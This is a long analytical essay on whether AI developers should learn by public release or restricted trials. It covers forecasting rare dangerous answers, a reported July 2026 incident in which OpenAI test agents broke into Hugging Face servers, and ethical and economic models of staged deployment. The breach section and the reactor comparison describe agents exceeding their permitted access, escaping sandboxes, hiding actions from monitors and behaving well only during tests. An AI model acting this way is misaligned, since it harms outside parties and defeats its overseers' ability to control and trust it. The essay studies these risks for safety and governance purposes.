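In an ordinary test, the model gets each question once and either passes or fails. But a model's answers vary, and it may refuse a question 9,999 times and then give a dangerous answer on the next attempt. Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a dangerous answer to each question, which they called the elicitation probability. Even when a model has passed every question in a set, these probabilities can still provide a warning, because some are much higher than others.

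The riskiest question in a large set is usually riskier than the riskiest in a small one, and the researchers found that the increase follows a pattern. They converted each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. So they fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to the number of questions expected in real use.

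Suppose a tester estimates that the riskiest of 100 questions gets a dangerous answer once in a million attempts (10^−6), and the riskiest of 1,000 once in 10,000 (10^−4). On the straight line, every tenfold increase in questions shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here a third. These invented figures give the following forecast.

| Number of questions | Chance that the riskiest one gets a dangerous answer | Basis |
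|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

The developer can also estimate the chance that at least one of *n* questions gets a dangerous answer as 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), where *p*ᵢ is the chance that question *i* gets one. This allows the failure rate to differ between questions. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk could be high even when no single question was likely to get a dangerous answer.

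They tested the method on machine-written requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried for the riskiest question, 72 percent fell within that range. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they encourage release. A factor of ten is still a wide margin for a release decision. If the forecast is one in 1,000 and the truth is one in 100, a developer could badly misjudge whether it has met its own threshold.

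Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular dangerous answer, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings of that answer. In a smaller experiment with full answers, the researchers correctly predicted three times out of four whether the riskiest question would produce a dangerous answer more than half the time. Their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions. They expect the line to fit larger increases too, but a forecast for a product with billions of queries would rely on it far beyond the range they tested.

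The method also assumes that people will ask the same sorts of questions after release as in the test, but abusers adapt. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test questions from past use or a small beta test. Forecasting therefore combines well with a restricted trial, which supplies realistic questions for estimating what happens when many more people ask them.

Extrapolation can estimate how often a very rare failure will occur, but the developer has to define that failure in advance. Replaying conversations can reveal failures nobody thought of if they are common enough. Neither method helps much with failures that are both rare and unforeseen, and the argument for learning from public release remains strongest for those.

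### The Hugging Face breach

All these substitutes protect the public only if a system that few people can use harms few people. In July 2026, OpenAI's own tests harmed outsiders. Metz reported for Bloomberg, in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, that the company had lowered its models' guardrails to evaluate how well they could attack computer systems. Two of the models broke into Hugging Face, apparently to obtain secret information that would help them in the evaluation. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which OpenAI identified as the main driver of the intrusion, was a research model that only OpenAI could use.

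Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI later found the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents had also reached a customer of another company, Modal Labs, and an account at another service.

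Keeping a model inside the company limits who can give it instructions, but doesn't by itself limit what the model can reach. For an agent that acts on computer networks, what it can reach matters more. Other companies besides OpenAI have learned this. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had both since said their models hacked real systems during testing before release.

The breach is still a poor argument for releasing early. Releasing the research model to the public would have given more people access to it without making OpenAI's test environment any safer. The breach does undermine the assumption that a closed test needs less protection than a public product. According to a heading in OpenAI's technical report (2026), the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If that is right, Hugging Face had less protection from OpenAI's private test than it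 would have had from the company's public service. A test of dangerous capabilities may need looser guardrails, since testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses every time. The developer then has to rely on containment and on people who stop the test when something looks wrong.

OpenAI had the chance to stop the attack. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided to let the evaluation continue. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, noted that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. Restricted access is supposed to allow close observation, but in this case Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI contacted it.

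Better containment takes time and money. After the breach, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, tightened its research environments, and extended monitoring to all tool-using training and evaluations for models at least as capable as Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. Any comparison between a long internal trial and an early release should include these delays and expenses.

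A longer internal trial also extends the period in which outsiders see little. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, warned that companies would first use their most advanced systems internally, where governance appeared to be absent. It also suggested that companies might cut back outside access for competitive gain, so restricting access can benefit them. Public failures bring complaints and press attention, which often push a company to improve its product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that internal use brings neither, and contrasts it with nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and with drug trials, whose protocols go to the regulator before testing starts.

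Outsiders can study unreleased models if companies give them access. METR, an independent research organisation, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing. After the breach, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to analyse what its agents had done. But OpenAI set the scope. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which left out the warnings of May and June.

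## The case against testing on the public

Supporters of early release and supporters of restricted access both accept that a developer may let people use a system it doesn't fully understand, though they disagree about how many people and how soon. A third group asks what gives the developer that right.

When a company releases a chatbot partly to find out what harm it does, the company learns from the people who get hurt. They include users, few of whom could have known what they were agreeing to, and people who never chose to take part, such as someone who receives a scam email written with the chatbot's help. The company designs the test, gains customers and income from it, and decides whether the results are good enough to continue, which would be a serious conflict of interest in medical research.

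The objection so far applies to many risky products, but it is much stronger when a single error can do severe damage. Trial and error works only while people can recover from each error and use what they learned, and after a bad enough failure nobody may be able to do so. Suppose each launch carries a 2 percent chance of a serious failure. The chance of at least one is about 22 percent over 12 launches and 64 percent over 50. Learning from each launch should lower the 2 percent, but if each new model can also do more damage when it fails, the expected harm may rise even as failures become rarer.

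### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October 2026, *The Atlantic* published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" by David Robinson, who had spent three and a half years at the company. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, reprints passages in which Robinson says he led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. A Reuters article, published in The Business Times as *'Time for trial and error is over'*, credits him only with helping to draft the framework, but either role gave him inside knowledge of OpenAI's release process.

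Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'*, he argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the stakes of those failures grow as the technology becomes more capable. He concluded that "the time for trial and error is over" if companies can no longer safely learn from mistakes after they happen.

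David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. In an NPR interview published by WBOI as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. Aviation has enough fail-safes that the mistake doesn't bring down the plane. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

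His criticism is narrower than the general objection to testing on the public. He told NPR that iterative deployment "worked well when we were dealing with chatbots", but that agents that act in the world require much more rigour. The failures he cited, including the Hugging Face breach and a model getting around limits on its internet access, also happened during testing and training. They are direct evidence only of how OpenAI runs its private experiments, though it's reasonable to infer that a company which misjudges the dangers of its own tests may also misjudge those of a launch.

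Brundage, who had defended the GPT-2 release as an early case of iterative deployment, later wrote in posts collected by thezvi that he regretted helping to spread the term, which "maybe briefly made sense in the GPT-3 era." He still thought developers should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way. But he objected to companies shipping products with "already-known flaws", because this speeds up shipping without speeding up learning. His objection is a good one, because a developer that already knows about a flaw can't justify exposing people to it as a way to discover it, although the developer might still learn how often the flaw causes harm.

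An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that iterative deployment had been "a massive success". He argued that if it has now become too dangerous to take much further, people will have learned this through iterative deployment. But the most alarming evidence of 2026 came from OpenAI's test environment, before any release. Discovering the dangers of iterative deployment by doing it also keeps people safe only if the company then stops.

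An OpenAI spokesperson responded to Robinson by telling Reuters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, the company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and improving live monitoring. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a process much closer to what Robinson had asked for. A model now moves from isolated research environments to staff and then to outside users, with a safety review before each move and several layers of protection at every stage. OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. It presented the changes as a response to the July breach, so they may not have been prompted by the essay.

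### Reactors and airliners

If three redundant safeguards each fail once in 100 uses, and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million. But if one cause can disable all of them, they may fail together as often as once in 100. Engineers therefore try to give a reactor safeguards that work on different principles and don't share a power supply.

An AI agent can itself be the common cause. A model skilled enough to break out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, may also be skilled enough to hide its actions from a monitor. Robinson told NPR that companies are training AI with "a great ability to break out of sandboxes", and Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports his concern that models may recognise a safety test and behave well only for its duration. A reactor doesn't look for gaps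 in its containment, but a capable agent might, so three layers of protection around it may be worth much less than the multiplication suggests.

OpenAI accepts part of the comparison. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published five days before Robinson's essay, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind other dangerous industries use. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

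If a developer can't yet make the kind of case that an aircraft manufacturer has to make, a critic will say it should wait until it can, and a defender will say it can learn how only by working with successive models. Robinson thinks some of the missing knowledge won't come from more effort of the present kind. In an interview on *The Ezra Klein Show*, he called alignment (getting AI systems to act on human goals and values) a science problem and said "we don't know how" to solve it. thezvi agrees, and expects even nuclear-style safety practice to be inadequate for systems more intelligent than people.

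Aviation has also learned much from accidents. Boeing's 737 MAX entered service with flight-control software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators then grounded the model, for about 20 months in the United States. The crashes revealed a fault that certification had missed, much as the deploy-to-learn argument would predict. But the fault was a lack of the redundancy that Robinson recommends, and regulators outside the company had the power to ground the aircraft. They still let it keep flying after the first crash, so outside authority doesn't guarantee a prompt stop.

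### Society as a laboratory

Sociologists and philosophers were discussing experiments on the public long before chatbots. In *Society as a Laboratory* (1994), the German sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer argued that modern science was extending its research, and the risks of that research, beyond the laboratory into society. Nobody can learn everything about how nuclear plants fail without building them, or about what genetically modified organisms do in the wild without releasing them. Introducing such a technology is therefore partly an experiment, even if its promoters say they are only applying finished knowledge.

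The deploy-to-learn argument in effect describes public release as an experiment, in which a company releases a system to find harms it says it can't find in the laboratory. OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview". Critics and defenders of early release therefore have little reason to argue about whether it is an experiment, and can argue instead about what makes such an experiment acceptable.

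In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can change a technology easily in its early days but don't yet know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy and everyday life that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. An early British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was dust from untarred roads, and it could not have foreseen the later problems clearly enough to act on them.

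Iterative deployment partly answers this dilemma, since OpenAI wants to discover the effects of AI while systems are weak and the stakes are low. But a wide release helps with only half of the dilemma, because it brings knowledge sooner but also makes millions of people depend on the product sooner. Collingridge recommended choices that would be easy to correct if they turned out badly. A small first release fits that advice better than a large one, because the developer learns something before the public has reorganised its work around the system.

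The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel started from Collingridge's dilemma in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). Since people can't foresee what a new technology will do, he proposed treating its introduction as a social experiment and asking what would make that experiment responsible. He listed 16 conditions, based on principles that doctors and medical researchers use: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy, and be just. Van de Poel therefore offers a way to judge experiments on society rather than support for banning them.

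### Van de Poel's conditions and a chatbot launch

His first condition is that the experimenters have no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge. In 2022, OpenAI could plausibly claim this about much of what it hoped to learn from ChatGPT. Developers can now replay old conversations or run longer restricted trials, so they can make this claim only for failures that are both rare and unforeseen.

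**Consent.** People who signed up for ChatGPT in 2022 knew that it was new, and OpenAI warned them that it could respond to harmful instructions, which is more than many companies tell their buyers. People can consent to risks that nobody knows yet, as volunteers in the first trial of a drug do. But researchers tell those volunteers what the study is for, what might go wrong, and how to leave, and check that they understood. Accepting a website's terms is much weaker consent. Bystanders give no consent, such as a teacher whose pupils start submitting machine-written essays, and they can't opt out of the effects.

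Van de Poel recognised that individual consent is often impractical for a technology that affects whole communities. He proposed that a democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment, and that the people affected should be informed, have some influence over it, and be able to leave. ChatGPT's users could send OpenAI feedback and stop using the product, but bystanders had no comparable influence.

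Van de Poel's condition is that experimenters start small and expand deliberately, both to avoid large-scale harm and to learn better. ChatGPT's launch did badly by this standard. OpenAI went straight from a small paid trial to a launch open to anyone, and if the staff betting pool is any guide, nobody chose the scale of the experiment. The company could have kept a waiting list, as it had for GPT-3. Its later promise to broaden access steadily is much closer to van de Poel's condition.

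A hosted chatbot meets the monitoring condition better than most earlier technologies. OpenAI can search conversations for signs of trouble, while a car manufacturer in 1910 had no record of what customers did with their cars. But OpenAI can't see what users do with the chatbot's advice outside the product, and it seldom hears from people who receive scam emails written with the chatbot. Van de Poel also wanted experimenters to protect privacy while they monitor, which is difficult when people tell a chatbot about their health and their marriages.

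OpenAI hosts its models, so it can withdraw them more easily than a company could withdraw a dam or a pesticide, though withdrawal doesn't undo harm already done. Van de Poel also required willingness to stop, which shrinks as customers and income grow. A government can sometimes force a company to stop. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks.

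Early release spreads risks and benefits unevenly. Users get a useful product, often free, but OpenAI keeps the income and the knowledge, and the worst harms are likely to fall on people who are already ill, very young, or easily misled. Van de Poel wanted experimenters to exclude vulnerable people, give them extra protection, or make sure they benefit especially. If a chatbot is open to everyone, the developer can't exclude vulnerable people without a way to recognise them, so it has to rely on extra protection. The developer could exclude most of them from the first months by starting with adult volunteers.

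He also wanted experimenters to make any harm reversible or compensate for it. A company that calls its release a test could set money aside for people the test injures, which would give it a financial reason to keep the test small.

**Independent review.** No outside body had to approve ChatGPT before its launch. OpenAI has since brought in more outside reviewers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will study its models and safeguards from inside the company. The assessors may see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will have six people working at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

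In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's September promise of evaluators with the same access as employees. Apollo, for instance, can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The first assessments also concentrate on training and internal use, so they will reveal little about effects on the public.

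Reviewing a decision is also different from being able to block it. Under OpenAI's November process, the company decides whether a model may advance. Its own advisory group may review the decision, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees the process. A hospital's ethics committee, by contrast, can stop a study from starting. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. If such an institution could also block a release, the arrangement would come close to meeting van de Poel's condition.

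The case for outside review applies even if OpenAI's researchers are conscientious, because a researcher is a poor sole judge of an experiment that her employer needs to succeed. Robinson described OpenAI's staff as smart and hard-working. California takes a harsher view in a lawsuit, which alleges that the company's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro.

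### Medicines before and after approval

Defenders of early release can point out that medicine also learns from the public. Trials usually give a new drug to a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then perhaps 3,000. A trial of 3,000 patients has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. For a side effect that affects one in 10,000, the chance is only about 26 percent. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of harm after they approve a drug, and sometimes withdraw it. Few people think doctors should wait to prescribe a drug until trials have found every rare reaction.

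But a drug reaches the public only after the manufacturer has compared it with a placebo or an existing treatment in volunteers who gave informed consent, and a regulator with no stake in sales has judged that its benefits outweigh its known risks. The trials remove much of the uncertainty, and ordinary patients face what remains. The drug comparison therefore supports watching a chatbot closely after release, but not using the release in place of trials.

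Medicine also shows how hard it can be to learn from use alone. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for about five years before withdrawing it in 2004. The decisive evidence came from a placebo-controlled trial, in which patients who took Vioxx for longer than 18 months had more heart attacks and strokes. Many people who take painkillers have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one couldn't tell whether the drug had caused it.

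A chatbot developer faces the same difficulty. Among a billion users, many will have a mental health crisis in any given month, and the developer can't tell from conversation logs how many would have had one without the chatbot. To find out, it needs a similar group of people who don't have the chatbot. It could create one by admitting applicants through a lottery and following both the winners and the losers for six months. If it opens the product to everyone on the first day, it loses that comparison group, probably for good. For slow harms, a developer can learn less from an immediate public release than from a gradual one.

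The comparison with drug approval has limits that favour the defenders of early release. A drug is a fixed substance for a named condition, whereas people use a chatbot for almost anything, and its developer may change it every few weeks. A model would be obsolete by the end of a trial that lasted several years. Regulators would also have to decide which of its many uses to test. Drug-style approval suits a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression better than it suits a general assistant, although people will also ask the general assistant about their depression.

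In another respect, the drug comparison is too favorable to AI. A medicine mostly endangers the patient who takes it, and that patient can weigh the danger against the hope of a cure. A chatbot or an agent can harm people who get no benefit from it. Putting them at risk needs a stronger justification than putting a patient at risk, and their consent is the hardest for a developer to get.

### Ordinary software

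Software companies have long released imperfect products and fixed them while people used them. They release calendar apps without ethics review, and if an app shows the wrong time zone, the company can quickly correct it. Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly ask why a chatbot should be treated differently.

Developers can find many of a chatbot's faults by releasing it, with little harm to the public. If it formats tables badly, refuses harmless questions, or writes dull birthday poems, users notice at once, lose little, and can go elsewhere. Requiring independent approval to catch such faults would be unreasonable. Robinson's remark that the approach worked well for chatbots fits these cases.

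The reply is weaker when users can't see the fault. They notice when an app crashes, but a false medical answer may read exactly like a true one. Repair is also less reliable. A programmer can often find and correct the faulty line of code, while a developer that retrains a model to remove one fault may introduce another. With agents, an update may come too late. If an agent deletes a company's files or breaks into another company's servers, restoring the previous model, even the same afternoon, doesn't undo the damage.

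Careful software companies often release updates in stages, too. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once. It withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike afterwards promised to release such updates in stages.

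## When early release is the better choice in formal models

Several economists have built mathematical models of the choice between adopting a technology at once, trying it on a few people, and waiting. The models leave out most of what complicates a real launch, but a reader can see which assumption produces which answer. They reach opposite conclusions mainly because they start from different assumptions about how people discover a technology's harms.

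### Two periods and one uncertain product

A small example with invented numbers shows the basic trade-off. Suppose a company has built a product that is good with probability 0.8 and otherwise bad. When everyone uses it, a good product gives society 10 units of benefit per period, and a bad one does 30 units of harm. There are two periods, which count equally, and any use in the first period, even by a few people, reveals whether the product is good.

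Releasing the product to everyone is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per period on average. A company that knows whether its product is good will release it only if it is, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The table shows each choice's total over both periods.

| Choice in the first period | Total if the company can withdraw the product | Total if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
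| Release to a tenth of users | 0.2 + 8 = 8.2 | 0.2 + 8 − 0.6 = 7.6 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Wait while research reveals the answer | 0 + 8 = 8 | 0 + 8 = 8 |

If the company can't withdraw the product, everyone who received it in the first period keeps it in the second. After a full release, all users keep it, so the company learns the truth too late to act on it. After the trial, only a tenth of users keep it, so the loss from a bad product is 3 instead of 30. The 0.6 in the table is 0.2 × 3.

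In practice, withdrawing a product often works only partly. Suppose withdrawing a bad product fails with probability *η*. Full release is then worth 10 − 6*η* and the trial is worth 8.2 − 0.6*η*, so full release is better only if withdrawal fails less than a third of the time.

A trial can be better than full release even when a bad product can be fully withdrawn. If the chance of a bad product is 30 percent instead of 20, full release loses 2 on average in the first period and gains 7 in the second, for a total of 5. The trial loses only 0.2 and gains the same 7, for a total of 6.8. The trial is better whenever the chance of a bad product is above 25 percent, because full release then does more harm than good on average in the first period.

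The company's preference may differ from society's. Suppose the company collects the whole benefit but bears only a third of the harm, so that it loses 10 a period if the product is bad. A full release is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 a period to the company. If withdrawal is impossible, full release is worth 6 + 6 = 12 to the company and the trial is worth 0.6 + 8 − 0.2 = 8.4. It will choose full release, which is worth 4 to society, compared with 7.6 for the trial. If withdrawal is possible, the company and society both prefer full release.

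### When time alone brings the evidence

In the example, waiting is worth 8 if research settles the question in the meantime, but only 2 if nobody learns anything. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn while they wait. In their model, each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have already switched can't go back. Their example is secondary schools, which may be unable to remove language models even after it becomes clear that pupils learn less.

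Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If *μ* is the probability that a disaster will ever happen, and *λ* is the rate at which it arrives if it will, then *μ* falls at the rate *λμ*(1 − *μ*). In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, *μ* starts at 20 percent and the average wait for a disaster, if one will happen, is 20 years. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* drops to about 8 percent, and after 40 it drops to about 3 percent.

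In the model, the best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. Adoption begins slowly and speeds up later. In a numerical example, half the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. The faster-improving technology spreads more slowly because it does more damage when it goes wrong, and because most of its benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay matters little.

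This is a strong argument for delay if evidence arrives at the same speed however few people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose that assumption mostly for simplicity, and they defend it by noting that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. That is true of some harms. For example, a researcher can show, without anyone losing money, that a model writes convincing scam emails. But 20 years without evidence of harm are not very reassuring if hardly anyone used the technology in that time.

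A single developer that delays release may lose little information, because it can learn by watching its competitors' products. This doesn't work if every developer delays, since there are then no products to watch.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies left to themselves adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Sometimes they also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Their example is disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but still profitable for social media platforms. They suggest taxing use in each sector, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. They call their parameter values hugely uncertain, so the 40 to 60 years should not be read as a recommendation for chatbots.

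### When only use brings the evidence

Gans (2024) made the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his model, people can discover harm only through use, and the chance of noticing it equals the share of the population that has adopted the technology. Releasing to a tenth of the population therefore exposes a real harm with probability 0.1, and releasing to everyone is certain to expose it.

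Let *b* be the benefit per period, *d* the damage if the technology is harmful, *μ* the chance that it is, and *δ* the weight on the second period. If society can reverse its choice, full adoption is worth *b* − *μd* in the first period and *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* in the second, when it goes on only if no harm has appeared. The sum is positive as long as *μ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*). (Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in his proof give a plus.)

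In the worked example, *b* is 10 and *d* is 40, since a bad product does 30 more harm than good. With equal weight on both periods, the limit is 20/50, or 40 percent. Someone who puts the chance of harm between 25 and 40 percent expects a net loss in the first period but should still adopt fully because of what everyone will learn. At 30 percent, the trial was the better choice in the example, but under Gans's assumption full adoption is better, because a trial with a tenth of the users has only a tenth of the chance of finding anything.

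If adoption can't be reversed, starting with a partial release can again be better than releasing to everyone, but the gain is modest. Under Gans's assumption, and with the original 20 percent chance of harm, the best first step is a release to two thirds of users, worth 4.67 compared with 4 for full release. A trial on a tenth of users is worth only 2.74, because if the product is harmful, the trial has a 90 percent chance of missing the harm, and the company then releases the product to everyone.

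The chance to learn can also justify releasing a product that would otherwise seem too risky. With Gans's payoffs and a 26 percent chance of harm, someone who expected to learn nothing would never adopt the product, but someone who expected to learn from its use should give it to just under half of users in the first period, even though it can't be taken back from them.

A small trial is useful only if it has a good enough chance of finding the harm. In the example without withdrawal, a trial on a tenth of users is better than full release if it has more than a one-in-three chance of exposing a bad product. A trial of that size would easily exceed that chance for moderately rare failures in single conversations, but not for effects on whole institutions. Gans thinks laboratory study can identify a technology's direct effects but not those that appear after people have changed their behaviour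 in response.

He also finds that preparing for harm can weaken the case for speeding up adoption in order to learn, because a government that has already invested in limiting the damage gains less from discovering it early. Throughout, Gans describes what a planner who cares about everyone should do. A company that cites his result to support its own launch would have to show that it counts harm to other people as fully as such a planner would.

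### Choosing the size of a trial

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quote Sam Altman as saying in 2025 that the only way to address AI's risks appropriately "is to ship product and learn." In their model, the developer can also test the product on a limited group of users and choose the size of that group.

The probability that a test with *n* users produces useful information is (*n*/*κ*)^*α*. Here *κ* is the number of users at which information is certain, and *α*, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how quickly small tests become informative. If *κ* is a million and *α* is one half, a test with 10,000 people has a 10 percent chance of producing information, and a test with 250,000 has a 50 percent chance. If *α* is close to zero, almost any trial produces information, as in the worked example. If *α* is close to one and *κ* is the whole population,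 the formula nearly matches Gans's assumption. Much of the dispute over whether to release early or restrict access is about which values of *α* and *κ* fit real harms.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that the developer should skip the test and release to everyone when the expected harm to other people is small compared with what users gain. When the expected harm is larger, the developer should first test the product on a group whose size depends on how much the results could be worth and how much harm the test is likely to do, then either release the product widely or drop it.

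In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, an unregulated developer tests too little because it charges users for the benefit and bears little of the harm to everyone else. At intermediate levels of risk, it releases products that society would rather test, and later keeps products on the market that society would rather withdraw. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume, without trying to prove it, that developers are more optimistic about the risks than everyone else, given the common worry that developers underestimate harm.

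The obvious remedy is to make developers pay for all the harm they cause, but this works only if developers and society agree about the risk. In the worked example without withdrawal, a company liable for the full 30 would value full release at 16 and the trial at about 10 if it put the chance of a bad product at 5 percent. It would release to everyone and expect to pay hardly any damages. It would prefer full release whenever it put the risk below one in seven, or about 14 percent. So a fairly ordinary difference of opinion, 14 percent instead of 20, is enough to defeat the remedy.

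A regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on the expected harm and adjusted for the developer's optimism. But the regulator can't see what the developer believes, and the developer would pay less if it pretended to be worried.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a regulator that decides twice. It first either allows immediate release or requires a limited test. If it requires a test, it then uses the results to decide whether the product may go to everyone or has to be withdrawn. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. Similar tests already exist in finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has let companies try new products on limited numbers of customers since 2015, and more than 50 regulators have adopted the approach.

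How well the proposal works depends on the regulator's judgement. The model measures welfare by society's beliefs about the risk, so a regulator that shares society's exaggerated fear and blocks a harmless product still counts as having acted correctly. Defenders of early release would not accept that measure, because they think excess caution is the more common mistake.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

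Developers learn about harms both from use and from the passage of time, and detecting some harms requires both. A side effect may appear only after many people have used a product for years, so neither a brief mass release nor a long trial with a few users would reveal it. The model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for such harms.

In one model, a company expands a technology over time and can't scale it back. Compared with society, the company gains more from success or suffers less from failure. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns, what it has already found out, or exactly what it wants.

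Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend that the regulator work out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. That pace becomes the maximum, and the regulator revises it as evidence comes in. In an invented example, the limit for a chatbot might be 10,000 users in the first month and 100,000 in the second if nobody has reported serious harm, with no increase while the regulator looks into a bad report. This is in effect staged release, with the regulator rather than the developer deciding when a stage has succeeded.

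The regulator can leave the company free to choose its pace below the limit, because the company is keener to expand than society is. If such a company goes slower than the rules allow, it has probably seen something worrying or thinks it will soon learn more, and society benefits from the delay too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst-case guarantee than this one, and that it is the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

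In the worked example without withdrawal, the company would run the trial if the regulator limited release to one tenth of users in the first period. Society's payoff would be 7.6 instead of 4, and the regulator wouldn't need to know what share of the harm the company bears.

The guarantee depends on the company being keener to deploy than the regulator. A maximum on deployment won't speed up a company that is too timid, so the model doesn't address Brockman's complaint about restricted access. The regulator must also be able to observe how widely a company has deployed its technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open what the limits should be, who should set them, and how to enforce them.

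They think the 2023 call to pause the training of the largest AI models was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal. They therefore aren't arguing for slowing down as such. That version of their paper dates from June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### When learning first stops paying

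A delay is useful only if somebody uses it to learn, and even then it may come too late. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) studies this for a laboratory that can pause development to do safety research. The paper is about when to build stronger models, not when to release them, but its reasoning applies to any plan to learn before acting.

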